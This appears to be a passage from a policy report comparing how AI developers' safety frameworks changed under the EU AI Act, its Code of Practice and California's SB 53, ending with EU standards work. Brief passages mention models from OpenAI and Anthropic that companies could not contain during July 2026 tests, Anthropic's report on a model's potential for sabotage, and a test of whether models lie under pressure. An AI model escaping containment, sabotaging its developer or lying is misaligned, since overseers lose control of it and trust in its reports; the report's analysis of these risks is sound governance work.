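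OpenAI's compliance text is in some places less demanding than its voluntary Preparedness Framework. The framework requires safeguards during development for a model that reaches the Critical threshold. In the compliance text, OpenAI promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable, but it sets no equally clear rule for halting development. OpenAI also writes that it "may" seek help from outside experts, whereas the EU Code normally requires independent evaluation. The fuller document that OpenAI gives the AI Office could be stricter.

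OpenAI lists its existing certification under ISO 27001, an international standard for information security, among its security measures, but says only that ISO/IEC 42001, the management standard for AI, "informed" its approach. OpenAI could therefore breach its framework by losing the ISO 27001 certificate, but probably not by ignoring ISO/IEC 42001.

### Risks that appear only in the compliance texts

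OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, tracked persuasion as one of four risks. Version 2 dropped persuasion in April 2025, three months before the EU Code came out. The 2026 compliance framework covers it again, under the Code's term "harmful manipulation".

OpenAI's commitments on manipulation are weak. It estimates the probability and severity of the other three risks in the EU Code, but writes that it is still developing an approach to manipulation. It calls this work exploratory and suggests that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. It sets out no tiers for manipulation, although the Code requires measurable tiers for all four risks.

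If tests before a release showed that a new model changed voters' minds far more effectively than any human campaigner, the public text of OpenAI's framework would specify no particular consequence, because it has no tiers for manipulation. A comparable result for cyberattacks would put the model in a higher tier, and OpenAI would have to consider whether its safeguards were sufficient for that tier.

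The clearest addition in Anthropic's compliance framework is cyber offence. The framework also covers radiological and nuclear risks. Anthropic's old voluntary policy listed cyber operations as an ability under active assessment, but not as a formal risk category. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, point out that the February 2026 rewrite removed references to cyber operations, along with radiological and nuclear risks. They suggest that Anthropic may now think these risks are unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

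Scale may explain the difference. A cyberattack that does $2 billion of damage is a catastrophe under SB 53, but is much smaller than the disasters that Anthropic's voluntary policy has focused on. Anthropic still seems to think the law should address such attacks, since its June 2026 legislative proposal listed offensive cyber operations among four catastrophic risks that developers should have to test for (Anthropic, 2026).

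Anthropic has also added manipulation, but only to its compliance framework. The December 2025 announcement did not list it among the risks covered. On 2 March 2026 the company added tiers for harmful manipulation, described in its changelog as "nascent". The rewritten voluntary policy, published six days earlier, has no such category. Having these tiers puts Anthropic closer to the Code than OpenAI's public text is, but the word "nascent" suggests that Anthropic does not yet rely on them much.

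### Google changes the framework it already had

Google published version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework on 22 September 2025, about ten weeks after the EU Code. It added a capability threshold for models that could cause severe harm by systematically changing people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) attributes the addition to Google's own research on how generative AI manipulates people. It mentions collaboration with experts in industry, academia and government, but no law.

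Version 3.0 also loosened some rules. The previous version had set a threshold for AI that substantially accelerates AI development and gave doubling the 2020–2024 pace as an example. Google removed the example and the dates, leaving only "historical rates", though Flynn and colleagues described the thresholds as "sharpened". Google also replaced three named internal councils with an unnamed "appropriate governance function" and allowed itself to consider how much risk a model adds beyond what competitors already offer.

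Version 3.1 of Google's framework followed on 17 April 2026 and introduced tracked capability levels for harm that is significant but not severe. For example, a model that could help a small group injure several people in a chemical attack, but nothing larger, might stay below Google's older threshold for severe harm. Under version 3.1, it could reach the tracked level, and Google would have to assess the risk and reduce it to an acceptable level before a general release. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a post by a researcher at the research group GovAI, supports acting at a lower level of harm but criticizes Google for not explaining where significant harm ends and severe harm begins.

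Google also raised the security it recommends for models that reach its misuse thresholds. It had recommended level 2 of a five-level scale that the research organisation RAND devised for protecting model weights. The new "level 2+" adds protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. The EU Code requires every signatory to plan for the same attackers.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) does not present any change as a response to the AI Act or SB 53, and the nearest it comes to naming either is a footnote link to Anthropic's announcement about SB 53. Yet parts of it closely follow the Code:

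- Google will review the framework at least yearly, or sooner if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its adequacy, or Google's adherence to it, has been "materially undermined". The Code sets the same interval and uses the same test.
- It examines a model's "capabilities, propensities, and affordances", which are the Code's categories for finding risks.
- It recommends "hardening interface-access to unreleased model parameters", the same awkward phrase that appears in the Code and in OpenAI's compliance text.
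- It ends its risk process with a "risk acceptance determination", the Code's name for that step.

Google has one framework, so these changes apply wherever it offers its models. In practice, Google can still accept security below level 2+, for instance if it matches what other companies apply to similar models.

### Microsoft, Meta, xAI and Amazon

Microsoft gave the clearest legal reason for a change, and that change made its framework less demanding. In February 2025 it promised to discuss improvements to the framework every six months, but a year later it changed this to at least every twelve months. Microsoft wrote in its changelog that it adjusted the timing "to align with regulatory obligations", but didn't mention that reviews would become less frequent. SB 53 and the EU Code both require a yearly review, so Microsoft lowered its promise to the legal minimum.

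Meta's original framework barred the release of a model that reached its "high" risk threshold until the company had reduced the risk. Version 2, from April 2026, replaces "do not release" with "deploy with mitigations". Meta now releases such a model only if it has strong evidence that the safeguards bring the risk down to moderate or lower. The practical difference may be small if Meta applies that test strictly. Meta's changelog lists the change but does not attribute it to a law. The same revision added 57 commitments, more than any other revision Zhu examined.

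An earlier change at Meta attracted less attention. In March 2025, the company replaced its framework with an edited file under the same version number. The new file no longer covered models that match the most advanced ones without exceeding them. SB 53 would now require Meta to publicly justify a material change like this.

xAI called its policy a "Risk Management Framework" until 30 December 2025, when it became the "Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework". The name is SB 53's term for the required document with one abbreviation spelled out. Only nine commitments changed in substance or were new, so for the most part xAI was relabelling a policy it already had.

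xAI's next revision, on 30 June 2026, went much further. The company had promised to deploy a system only if it was dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether a model lies under pressure. The new text replaces this number with "systemic risk acceptance criteria" and a margin of security, both concepts from the EU Code. Readers could have checked the old rule against a published test result, but they cannot check the new one that way. The Code also calls for measurable tiers, so xAI had no reason under the Code to stop using a number.

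Zhu found no published explanation for any of xAI's revisions. The June revision changed or added 44 commitments, and SB 53 would normally require a justification by the end of July. xAI may have published one that Zhu missed, or it could argue that the changes were not "material", which the statute does not define.

Amazon has not published a new version of its safety framework since February 2025, although it signed the EU Code. The framework covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and automated AI research, but not manipulation. Amazon may still address manipulation in the fuller framework that it sends to the AI Office.

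### Chinese developers have no public text to compare

None of the twelve developers is Chinese. Zhu lists no framework from Zhipu.ai, which had promised one in Seoul. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025), part of a comparison of AI companies, also records no public framework at three of them.

So far, the laws have mainly changed the documents of companies that already had a voluntary framework. They do not appear to have led any Chinese developer to publish a first framework. Several Chinese companies have received questions from the AI Office, so they may have described their methods to it privately. Their models may also fall below SB 53's computing threshold.

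### METR turns the Code into a template

A company that wants to follow the Code can start from METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a model document for an imaginary developer. METR, which had proposed the first voluntary scaling policies, based the document mainly on the Code's safety chapter and secondarily on its own survey of company policies. It prepared an earlier version from the Code's third draft and updated it on 13 August 2025, about a month after the final text came out. Anyone may copy the template without permission.

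The template repeats the Code's definitions of the four main risks and fills in much of what the Code leaves to developers, including the risk tiers. METR suggests placing a model in the cyber tier when it succeeds half the time on attack problems that take a typical human expert eight hours. The AI research tier begins when a model can complete eight-hour projects with the same reliability, or when it more than doubles researchers' speed.

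METR warns that the Code does not prescribe these tiers and that the suggested safeguards may not be enough. However, some are stricter than those in the company frameworks. For dangerous biological and cyber abilities, METR recommends RAND's security level 3, while Google recommends 2+. Before a company uses a model that could automate much of its own research, METR wants an outside organisation to approve the argument that the model will not sabotage the company.

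The template's section on manipulation opens by instructing the developer to define a measurable tier. Hardly any company had done so when METR wrote this, and more than a year later the public texts from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are still exploratory or nascent. The difficulty therefore seems to be partly scientific. Researchers have a fairly clear idea of what it means to break into a computer, but much less agreement on how to measure when persuasion becomes dangerous.

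A developer could adopt the Code's structure by copying METR's template, even in a country where the Code has no legal effect. The template also makes it harder to tell where a developer's wording came from. OpenAI's and Google's frameworks both have sections on risk identification and risk acceptance, as METR's template does, and all three could have taken them from the Code. But OpenAI probably worked from the Code itself, because its definition of cyber offence ends with a list of examples, including automated vulnerability discovery and exploit generation, that appears in the Code but not in METR's template.

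### Which changes did the laws cause?

Companies can benefit from the reasons they give for a change. It suited Microsoft to blame the law for less frequent reviews, and Google had an interest in presenting its work on manipulation as its own initiative, whether or not the Code had sped it up.

Matching wording is stronger evidence of influence, especially when the phrase is unusual. It shows where a company got the wording, but not whether the company changed its practice. Google, for example, may have been examining its models' "propensities" for years under another name.

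Timing alone is weak evidence, particularly for the EU Code, because developers saw several drafts before the final text.

| Change | Stated reason | Wording | Timing | Legal influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's second framework | Both laws | Closely matches both | After both | Almost certain |
| Microsoft's yearly review | "Regulatory obligations" | Same interval as both | Month after SB 53 took effect | Very likely |
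| xAI's new title | None found | SB 53's term | Two days before SB 53 took effect | Very likely |
| Anthropic's manipulation tiers | Changing threat models | The Code's name for the risk | Seven months after EU duties began | Very likely |
| Google's new review and security rules | None | Several of the Code's phrases | Nine months after the Code | Likely |
| Google's manipulation threshold | Its own research | Differs from the Code | Ten weeks after the Code | Possible |
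| Meta's rule for high-risk models | None in the changelog entry | No clear match | Three months after SB 53 took effect | Unclear |

Anthropic's manipulation tiers are stronger evidence of the law's influence than Google's threshold, although neither company cited a law for them. Anthropic covered manipulation in its legal compliance document but not in its voluntary one, which is what a company would do if it were acting mainly because of the law. Google has only one document, so the same comparison isn't possible.

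Companies outside the laws provide another way to check whether the laws caused these changes. NVIDIA's framework covered manipulation in February 2025, five months before the final Code. This makes it less likely that Google added manipulation only because of the Code, and makes Google's own explanation more believable. Three smaller developers, Cohere, G42 and Magic, had published no new version of their frameworks by September 2026. That fits the idea that legal duties prompt revisions, but these companies may also have fewer staff to write them, and Amazon and NVIDIA had not published new versions either.

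Naver, a South Korean company, is unlikely to have trained a model above the computing threshold in California's SB 53, but it still revised its framework in July 2026. It dropped its goal of evaluating its systems every quarter, and of the 15 existing commitments that changed in substance, 11 became weaker or disappeared. A developer can evidently loosen its commitments without pressure from SB 53.

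Zhu's wider results suggest the same. Zhu matched the commitments in twelve pairs of successive versions and recorded whether each had become stronger or weaker. Of 306 existing commitments that changed in substance, 230 (75%) became weaker, disappeared or moved to another document. The share falls to just under half if 173 new commitments are included in the total. AI models did the first round of coding and only Zhu checked the results, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the general direction.

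In revisions published before SB 53 took effect, 78% of the changes to existing commitments weakened them, compared with 72% in later revisions. Much of the weakening came before the law took effect. For example, Anthropic weakened many commitments as early as October 2024, and in April 2025 OpenAI dropped a promise to enable outside research and government access. The small difference between the two periods is weak evidence about the law's effect, because a few companies made most of the changes.

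Version 3.1 of Google's safety framework still lets the company accept more risk from a model if competitors already offer a similar one with weaker safeguards. The EU's AI Office has since told signatories of the Code of Practice that it will accept such arguments only in exceptional circumstances, so Google's next version should be a better test of whether EU rules change these frameworks. If signatories narrow these clauses while developers outside the Code's reach keep theirs, the AI Office's interpretation will be the most likely reason.

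## Does a legal minimum raise voluntary commitments or replace them?

SB 53 and the AI Act set minimum duties that developers can exceed. The minimum could protect the stronger promises some companies had already made, or give those companies a reason to do no more than the law requires. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a useful test because the company rewrote it less than eight weeks after SB 53 took effect.

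### How a minimum could raise commitments

SB 53 makes large developers justify material changes in public, so it is harder for them to weaken a promise quietly, as Meta did in 2025. This protects a promise only if it is in the document that the law covers and the company minds public criticism.

A minimum could also stop less careful companies from undercutting more careful ones. Suppose, with invented figures, that a careful developer spends $40 million a year on safeguards and its rival spends $10 million. If a law requires both to spend at least $25 million and the rival spends only that, the gap between them falls from $30 million to $15 million. The careful developer can then more easily afford to keep spending $40 million.

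To keep cautious developers from losing customers to less cautious rivals, a legal minimum has to require the expensive safety measures. SB 53 and the EU Code both let developers set their own limits on risk, so a company that delays a dangerous model can still lose customers to a rival with a more permissive framework.

### How a minimum could replace them

The careful developer might instead cut its spending to $25 million. If customers ask only whether a supplier complies with the law, the extra $15 million wins no business, which was also a problem for the more demanding biofuel schemes. The two companies would then spend a total of $50 million, the same as before the law. This would still improve safety if most of the danger comes from the least careful developer, but would reduce it if the most careful developer also has the most dangerous models.

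Liability is another reason to promise less, and it could make companies less open about their mistakes. In October 2024 Anthropic published a list of ways it had fallen short of its own policy. It had finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. Under SB 53, a similar list of failures to follow a legally required framework could be an admission of several violations. But Anthropic responded to the missed deadline by extending the interval between tests from three months to six, without any legal pressure to do so.

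A company can keep an ambitious aim without liability for missing it by moving it to a document outside its legal framework and describing it as a goal.

### What Anthropic removed, recast and added

Anthropic's old policy implied that the company would pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities, but Williams and Freund, writing for the research group GovAI, point out that the policy always included an exception. The 2023 version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival being about to cause a global catastrophe. The 2024 version widened the exception to any case in which another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

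Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), effective 24 February, drops the language that implied a pause. A table in the policy lists what the company plans to do at each capability threshold beside what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations on its own.

For a model that could significantly help a well-supported team build new kinds of chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic recommends roughly RAND's security level 4, which is meant to stop theft by governments. But its own plan is to extend its existing level 3 safeguards to more uses of the model and to advise policymakers on the most likely threats. Under its old policy, Anthropic presented the higher standard as its own commitment.

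According to Williams and Freund, the rewrite did not lower any existing safeguard. Anthropic also promised to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards if they are more effective and cost about the same.

Anthropic added Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap. Every three to six months, it must publish a Risk Report describing the dangers of its public models and of some models it uses only internally, and explaining why it thinks the benefits justify the risks. Outside review is required only if a model is extremely capable and Anthropic has heavily redacted the report. The roadmap sets public goals, such as building an automated system that finds more ways around Anthropic's safeguards than the hundreds of people in its bug bounty programme. Anthropic grades its own progress and states that the goals are not hard commitments.

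### Why Anthropic changed the policy

Anthropic gives three reasons. The first is that its capability thresholds turned out to be ambiguous. Its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer show that the risk is low, but passing these tests does not show that the risk is high either. A longer laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and more powerful models had come out by the time such studies finished. The second reason is that the political climate had turned against regulation. The third is that no company could meet the highest security requirements alone, and RAND itself describes level 5 as currently impossible.

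Together, these factors create what Anthropic calls a collective action problem. If it paused while its rivals continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, puts more weight on flaws in the original design. He writes that the lack of regulation was already well known by 2026 and that the rewrite was mainly meant to fix what had not worked. Under the old policy, deciding that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have forced Anthropic to pause, which would have greatly harmed the company and, in his view, brought little public benefit. He felt enormous pressure to conclude that models had not crossed them, although he does not think Anthropic made unreasonable decisions. He also found that staff worked well towards difficult but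 achievable goals, such as blocking help with known biological weapons, but poorly towards safeguards that nobody knew how to build.

Karnofsky knows the policy from the inside, but he is also defending his own work, and a sceptic could question the timing of one change. Under the old policy, if a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, the company had to make a detailed case that it had dealt with the risk of models pursuing harmful goals. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic said its newest model had not crossed this threshold, but that ruling this out was becoming increasingly difficult. Version 3.0 removed the threshold two weeks later. Anthropic had not avoided the subject, since it had meanwhile published a report on the new model's potential for sabotage. The change fits both Karnofsky's account and the sceptic's, in which the company dropped a requirement shortly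 before it would have applied.

Williams and Freund first reacted negatively to version 3.0 but became more positive after studying it. They worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, since a troubling Risk Report will attract less attention than a broken promise to pause. They also think Anthropic could have kept more commitments of its own, such as minimum staffing for the Roadmap's goals. But they doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused, and they prefer an honest statement of its limits to a promise it would not keep. They conclude that whether the change does good overall depends on how Anthropic carries it out and how other companies react.

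### Did the new laws cause the rewrite?

No public evidence shows that these laws led Anthropic to change its promise to pause. Karnofsky had been pushing for the change since February 2025, seven months before California's governor signed SB 53. Anthropic's main complaint was that governments had done too little, and it welcomed SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU Code as the kind of transparency rules its policy was meant to encourage. Fear of liability could have been an unstated reason, but Anthropic had already written a separate framework for SB 53, so California probably would not have enforced the promise to pause.

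The laws may have made it easier for Anthropic to rewrite its policy. Version 3.0 says that Anthropic wants to focus the policy on the catastrophic risks it prioritises most, and a footnote adds that it does not use SB 53's definition of such risks. Because Anthropic has a separate document for complying with the law, it could narrow the policy without falling below a legal minimum.

SB 53 did not stop Anthropic from dropping its best-known promise, so the case counts against the idea that the law protects existing promises. Anthropic explained the change at length, but it had also published explanations of earlier changes when no law required them. The case also gives little support to the idea that liability pushes ambitious aims into non-binding texts. Anthropic weakened its aims, but they were in a voluntary policy both before and after the rewrite.

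Anthropic's argument about competitors is consistent with the case for a legal minimum, but it requires a much stricter minimum than current laws set. The company would need to know that its rivals also had to meet the expensive security standards, or pause if they could not. Williams and Freund argue that, by its own logic, Anthropic should push harder for stronger regulation.

### Later versions kept the new approach

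Anthropic issued four more versions by July 2026. Version 3.1, from 2 April, clarified that the company remains free to pause whenever it thinks that is appropriate, though this does not commit it to pausing. At the same time, Anthropic reported that it had met two Roadmap goals. One was to launch a set of ambitious security research projects, and Anthropic replaced it with more detailed goals for those projects.

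Version 3.2 strengthened outside oversight. It lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an Anthropic oversight body separate from the board, request an external review of a Risk Report, and the Trust must approve the reviewers.

The next two versions changed the thresholds. In February, the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons covered disasters far worse than Covid-19. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) also covers disasters about as large as Covid-19, but it requires a more specific ability. A model now has to replace the rare expertise of world-leading specialists, whereas before it only had to give a team significant help.

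Version 3.4 also gives two ways for a model to cross the threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or AI progress could double in speed, with automation a plausible cause of much of the increase. These descriptions are clearer than February's, but Anthropic still says it cannot commit to the industry recommendations on its own.

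The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of a slowdown or pause within days of each other, and that Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support one. All three attached heavy conditions, including that developers in several countries stop at the same time under terms everyone can verify.

### Should the voluntary policy stay separate from the legal one?

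A separate voluntary policy lets a company go further than the law. Anthropic can recommend that the whole industry adopt security that can withstand attacks by governments, without risking a fine if it falls short itself. It can also focus on larger disasters than those SB 53 defines, and revise its ideas quickly. If every sentence of the policy were enforceable, Anthropic's lawyers would probably remove the recommendations first, and legislators would lose a public statement of what a leading developer thinks safety requires.

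The disadvantage is that a reader has to compare two documents to find out what a company has promised and which promises a regulator can enforce. Journalists may quote the ambitious text while the company's legal duties come from the more cautious one. The company also has to keep the two consistent, and staff may not know which to follow if they conflict.

Williams and Freund mention Anthropic's separate compliance framework without objecting to it, but they point out that the information in Anthropic's Risk Reports appears broadly consistent with what SB 53 and the EU Code require companies to report to the authorities. This suggests that Anthropic could combine more of its paperwork than it does, although the Risk Reports are public and the reports to California and the AI Office are mostly confidential.

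One document could serve both purposes if the company clearly marked which parts were legal commitments and which were aims. Google has only one framework, but its readers still have to work out how firm each sentence is, so clear labelling would probably help more than merging the documents.

### What the scores measure

If the laws were raising standards, outside experts' scores for the companies' frameworks should be rising. The most detailed scoring is in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), by Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI. They compared twelve companies' frameworks with practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, using 65 criteria, each scored from 0% for no mention to 100% for exemplary treatment. Firm commitments ("we will") score higher than tentative ones ("we may consider").

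Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, was third with 24%, although SaferAI had helped write its framework. Meta scored 21%, Google DeepMind 20%, and Microsoft and Amazon 18% each. Cohere was last with 8%.

These scores are low partly because the standard is deliberately high. To see what was achievable, Stelling and colleagues combined the best scores that any company had earned on each criterion.

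| Part of the framework | Median company | Best practices combined |
|---|---|---|
| Finding risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing risks and setting limits | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

A legal minimum could probably raise governance scores fastest, because good practices already exist and most companies have not adopted them. G42, for example, has a management committee for AI risk and promises yearly outside audits. Setting limits on risk is harder because no company has a good method for others to copy, and every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would accept.

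The study cannot show whether the laws have changed these scores. It assessed version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, from May 2025, and does not cover version 3.0. Under the study's criteria, version 3.0 would probably lose points for the promises that Anthropic turned into recommendations and gain points for some of the new reporting. Stelling and colleagues scored Anthropic's voluntary policy instead of its compliance framework because they found the policy more comprehensive, so a company can earn a good score for promises that no regulator can enforce.

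### Have scores risen since the laws applied?

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, publishes a broader comparison twice a year. For the July 2026 edition, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. One area, safety frameworks, covered how companies identify, analyse and reduce risks, and who is responsible for managing them. Each expert chose how to weight the indicators, and the Institute averaged the grades.

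The December edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) came out just before SB 53 took effect, so the two editions allow a rough comparison. Overall scores range from 0 to 4.3. Zhipu.ai is now called Z.ai, and the table omits Mistral, which the December edition did not grade.

| Company | Framework grade, Dec 2025 | Framework grade, July 2026 | Overall score, Dec 2025 | Overall score, July 2026 | Current harms grade, July 2026 |
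|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | 2.67 | 2.66 | B- |
| OpenAI | C+ | C+ | 2.31 | 2.28 | C |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C | 2.08 | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | D+ | C- | 1.10 | 1.32 | D- |
| xAI | D+ | D | 1.17 | 0.65 | F |
| Z.ai | D- | D- | 1.12 | 0.88 | C- |
| Alibaba | F | D- | 0.98 | 0.87 | C- |
| DeepSeek | F | F | 1.02 | 0.47 | D- |

Grades did not generally improve. Of the five companies in the table that publish frameworks, two got a better framework grade, two got a worse one and OpenAI's stayed the same. The average overall score of the eight companies fell from 1.56 to 1.39, mostly because of xAI and DeepSeek. Only Meta's overall score rose.

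These numbers are a weak test of the laws. The Institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, five months after SB 53 took effect and before the Commission could fine anyone under the AI Act. It had also added two indicators and one expert since December. One of its indicators is whether a company has signed the EU Code, so signing can raise a company's grade even if nothing else changes.

The experts' comments are more informative than the grades. The Future of Life Institute found that companies had published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached, but that thresholds were rarely measurable and independent oversight remained weak. It also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned earlier promises to pause. Anthropic's framework grade still rose because the experts judged its framework the most detailed. One of them, however, thought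 its retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

So far, the frameworks have become more detailed, but some of their most important promises have become weaker. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concludes that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have a durable alternative. This is a third possibility, in which the law neither strengthens the old promises nor replaces them with anything as strong.

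The companies may also be influencing one another, as Williams and Freund feared. Meta replaced its "do not release" rule two months after Anthropic's rewrite. But OpenAI had made some of its requirements depend on competitors' behaviour earlier, in April 2025, so Anthropic did not start the trend.

### Do better documents mean safer conduct?

A company can write a good framework and ignore it, or take careful precautions that it never publishes. Stelling and colleagues give the example of xAI, which released its Grok 4 model in July 2025 without a report on its safety tests, despite committing to share the results. The model also exceeded the thresholds for cyberattack abilities in xAI's draft framework. The final version, published the following month, omitted those thresholds.

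Anthropic provides the best evidence that a written promise can change conduct. It says its policy led it to develop better filters for questions about chemical and biological weapons, which it began using in May 2025. Karnofsky says the work needed help from many teams with other priorities, and that a public commitment made that help easier to get. Both accounts come from the company, but it is plausible that a commitment would have this effect. Because the promise was voluntary, the example does not show that a legal duty would work as well.

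The Institute's grades for current harms, which cover safety tests, privacy and real incidents, match the framework grades only loosely. Z.ai and Alibaba, which publish no framework, got a C- for current harms, while Meta, whose framework got a C-, got a D-. The current-harms grades are weak evidence about catastrophic risk, which the frameworks are supposed to reduce.

The July 2026 break-ins are closer to that subject. They involved models from OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies with the highest overall scores, so a high score did not guarantee that a company could contain its own models during a test. This does not show that their frameworks are useless, since companies with more capable models and more extensive testing have more opportunities for this kind of failure.

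Both groups of researchers depend heavily on what companies choose to publish, and the Institute says it has to assume official reports are truthful. The yearly audits that Illinois requires from 2028 should give much better evidence of whether developers keep their promises.

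## How is the EU AI Act changing international AI standards?

ISO and the IEC published ISO/IEC 42001, their management standard for AI, on 18 December 2023, days after EU negotiators agreed on the AI Act. In *The role of harmonised standards as tools for AI act compliance* (2024), the law firm DLA Piper expected the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to adopt the text, which would then become a harmonised standard. The European Commission found it unsuitable, and a European committee wrote a separate standard. The international text has not visibly changed in response, so the Act's main effect on formal standards so far has been to add a second set of standards for Europe.

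### From the Commission's request to the Official Journal

The Commission first asked CEN and CENELEC for AI standards in May 2023, a year before the Act became law, and replaced the request with an amended version in 2025. The European Files, a policy magazine, lists the ten subjects of the 2023 request: risk management, data quality, record keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment (checking a system against the rules before it goes on sale).

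CEN and CENELEC do this work in Joint Technical Committee 21, or JTC 21, which they set up in June 2021. A standard goes through five steps:

1. Experts appointed by the national standards bodies agree on a draft.
2. The national bodies open the draft to public comment, a stage called the enquiry.
3. The members of CEN and CENELEC vote, and the two organisations publish the final text.
4. The Commission checks the text against the Act and its own request.
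5. If the Commission is satisfied, it cites the standard in the Official Journal, and the presumption of conformity begins.

The European Parliament or a member state can still object after the last step. The Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation.

The European Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that seven of its officials attend JTC 21 as observers. They explain what the Act requires but do not vote or write the text. In February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with the level of technical detail and with how the standards fitted together. The committee has a strong reason to act on such early objections, because the Commission later decides whether to cite the standards.

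The first standard to complete all five steps is EN 18286, on quality management. The draft, prEN 18286, went out for comment on 30 October 2025. According to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, CEN and CENELEC adopted the final version on 12 July 2026 and the citation appeared on 14 October. In July, CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) already called it the first harmonised standard for the Act, but the standard had no special legal effect until October, almost three and a half years after the first request.

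### How texts move between Europe and the rest of the world

ISO and CEN signed the Vienna Agreement in 1991, and the IEC and CENELEC signed a similar one, the Frankfurt Agreement, in 2016. Both are meant to stop European and international committees from writing different standards on the same subject.

European members can adopt a finished international standard unchanged, or European and international standards bodies can develop a text together. When they work together, one committee leads the drafting and both memberships vote on the same draft. Either side can lead under the Vienna Agreement, while under the Frankfurt Agreement CENELEC normally offers new work to the IEC first.

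European and international standards can therefore influence each other. When Europe adopts a finished international standard, it accepts wording that American, Chinese and Japanese experts helped to write. A requirement that began in EU law can also end up in a standard that companies use worldwide if European and international standards bodies work on it together. But countries outside Europe also vote on the international version and can reject a clause that they think serves only European law.

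JTC 21's international counterpart is SC 42, the joint ISO and IEC subcommittee for AI. JTC 21 has adopted several SC 42 standards as European standards, adding "EN" to their numbers. They include ISO/IEC 22989 on terminology and ISO/IEC 23894 on risk management. Adoption alone does not give a standard legal effect under the AI Act. The Commission has not cited EN ISO/IEC 23894, so following it does not give a company a presumption of conformity.

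### Why the Commission turned down ISO/IEC 42001

Article 17 of the Act requires anyone who supplies a high-risk AI system to have a quality management system, a documented set of procedures for designing, testing and monitoring the product. The Commission considered whether ISO/IEC 42001 could serve this purpose. It told the Ombudsman that it had found "foundational differences" between the two texts in the meaning of risk and the aims of their management systems.

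| Subject | ISO/IEC 42001 | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning of risk | The "effect of uncertainty", which can be good or bad (clause 3) | The probability of harm combined with its severity (Article 3) |
| Starting point | Risks that help or hinder the organisation's own AI objectives (clause 6.1.2) | Risks to health, safety and fundamental rights (Article 9) |
| Acceptable risk | The organisation sets its own criteria (clause 6.1.1) | The supplier must first reduce the risk through design as far as technically feasible (Article 9) |
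| Coverage | The organisation decides which of its activities to include (clause 4.3) | Every high-risk system that the supplier puts on the market (Articles 16 and 17) |
| Required measures | The organisation can leave out a listed control if it explains why (clause 6.1.3) | Thirteen elements that the system must include (Article 17) |
| Incidents | A plan for informing users (Annex A) | Reports to public authorities (Articles 17 and 73) |

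Suppose a company sells software that screens job applicants. In a test with 1,000 qualified applicants, 100 have taken a career break, most of them mothers. The software wrongly rejects 20 of these 100, and 45 of the other 900. Its overall error rate is 6.5%, below the company's target of 8%, but it rejects 20% of the applicants who took a break and only 5% of the rest.

A company that follows ISO/IEC 42001 should notice this gap. Clause 6.1.4 requires it to assess how its systems affect individuals and society, and to consider the results when it assesses risk. But it could still decide, under its own criteria, that the gap is acceptable because the product meets its target and customers are happy. It would keep its certificate as long as it had followed its procedures.

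Under the AI Act, the gap is a risk to the applicants' right not to suffer discrimination. The company must reduce that risk as far as technically feasible before selling the software, even if the overall error rate is low. The company still judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable, but it must base that judgement on the risk to applicants, regardless of its commercial targets.

The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, has the same objection to international AI standards in general. It argues that they tend to protect the objectives of organisations that use AI, while standards for the Act must address risks to individuals. It also wants standards to cover particular systems and products as well as how an organisation runs itself.

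ISO/IEC 42001 does address harm to people, since clause 6.1.4 requires organisations to assess how their AI systems could affect them. The more serious problem for the Commission is probably how much choice the standard leaves. An organisation can certify one department, set its own criteria and leave out controls. This flexibility makes sense in a standard for every kind of organisation in every country, but not in one that is supposed to show that a product meets the law.

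### What the European standard does instead

According to *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation*, an analysis by the law firm CMS, the draft of EN 18286 turns Article 17 of the AI Act into specific rules that companies can follow and auditors can check. The rules cover governance, documentation, the product's life cycle and evidence.

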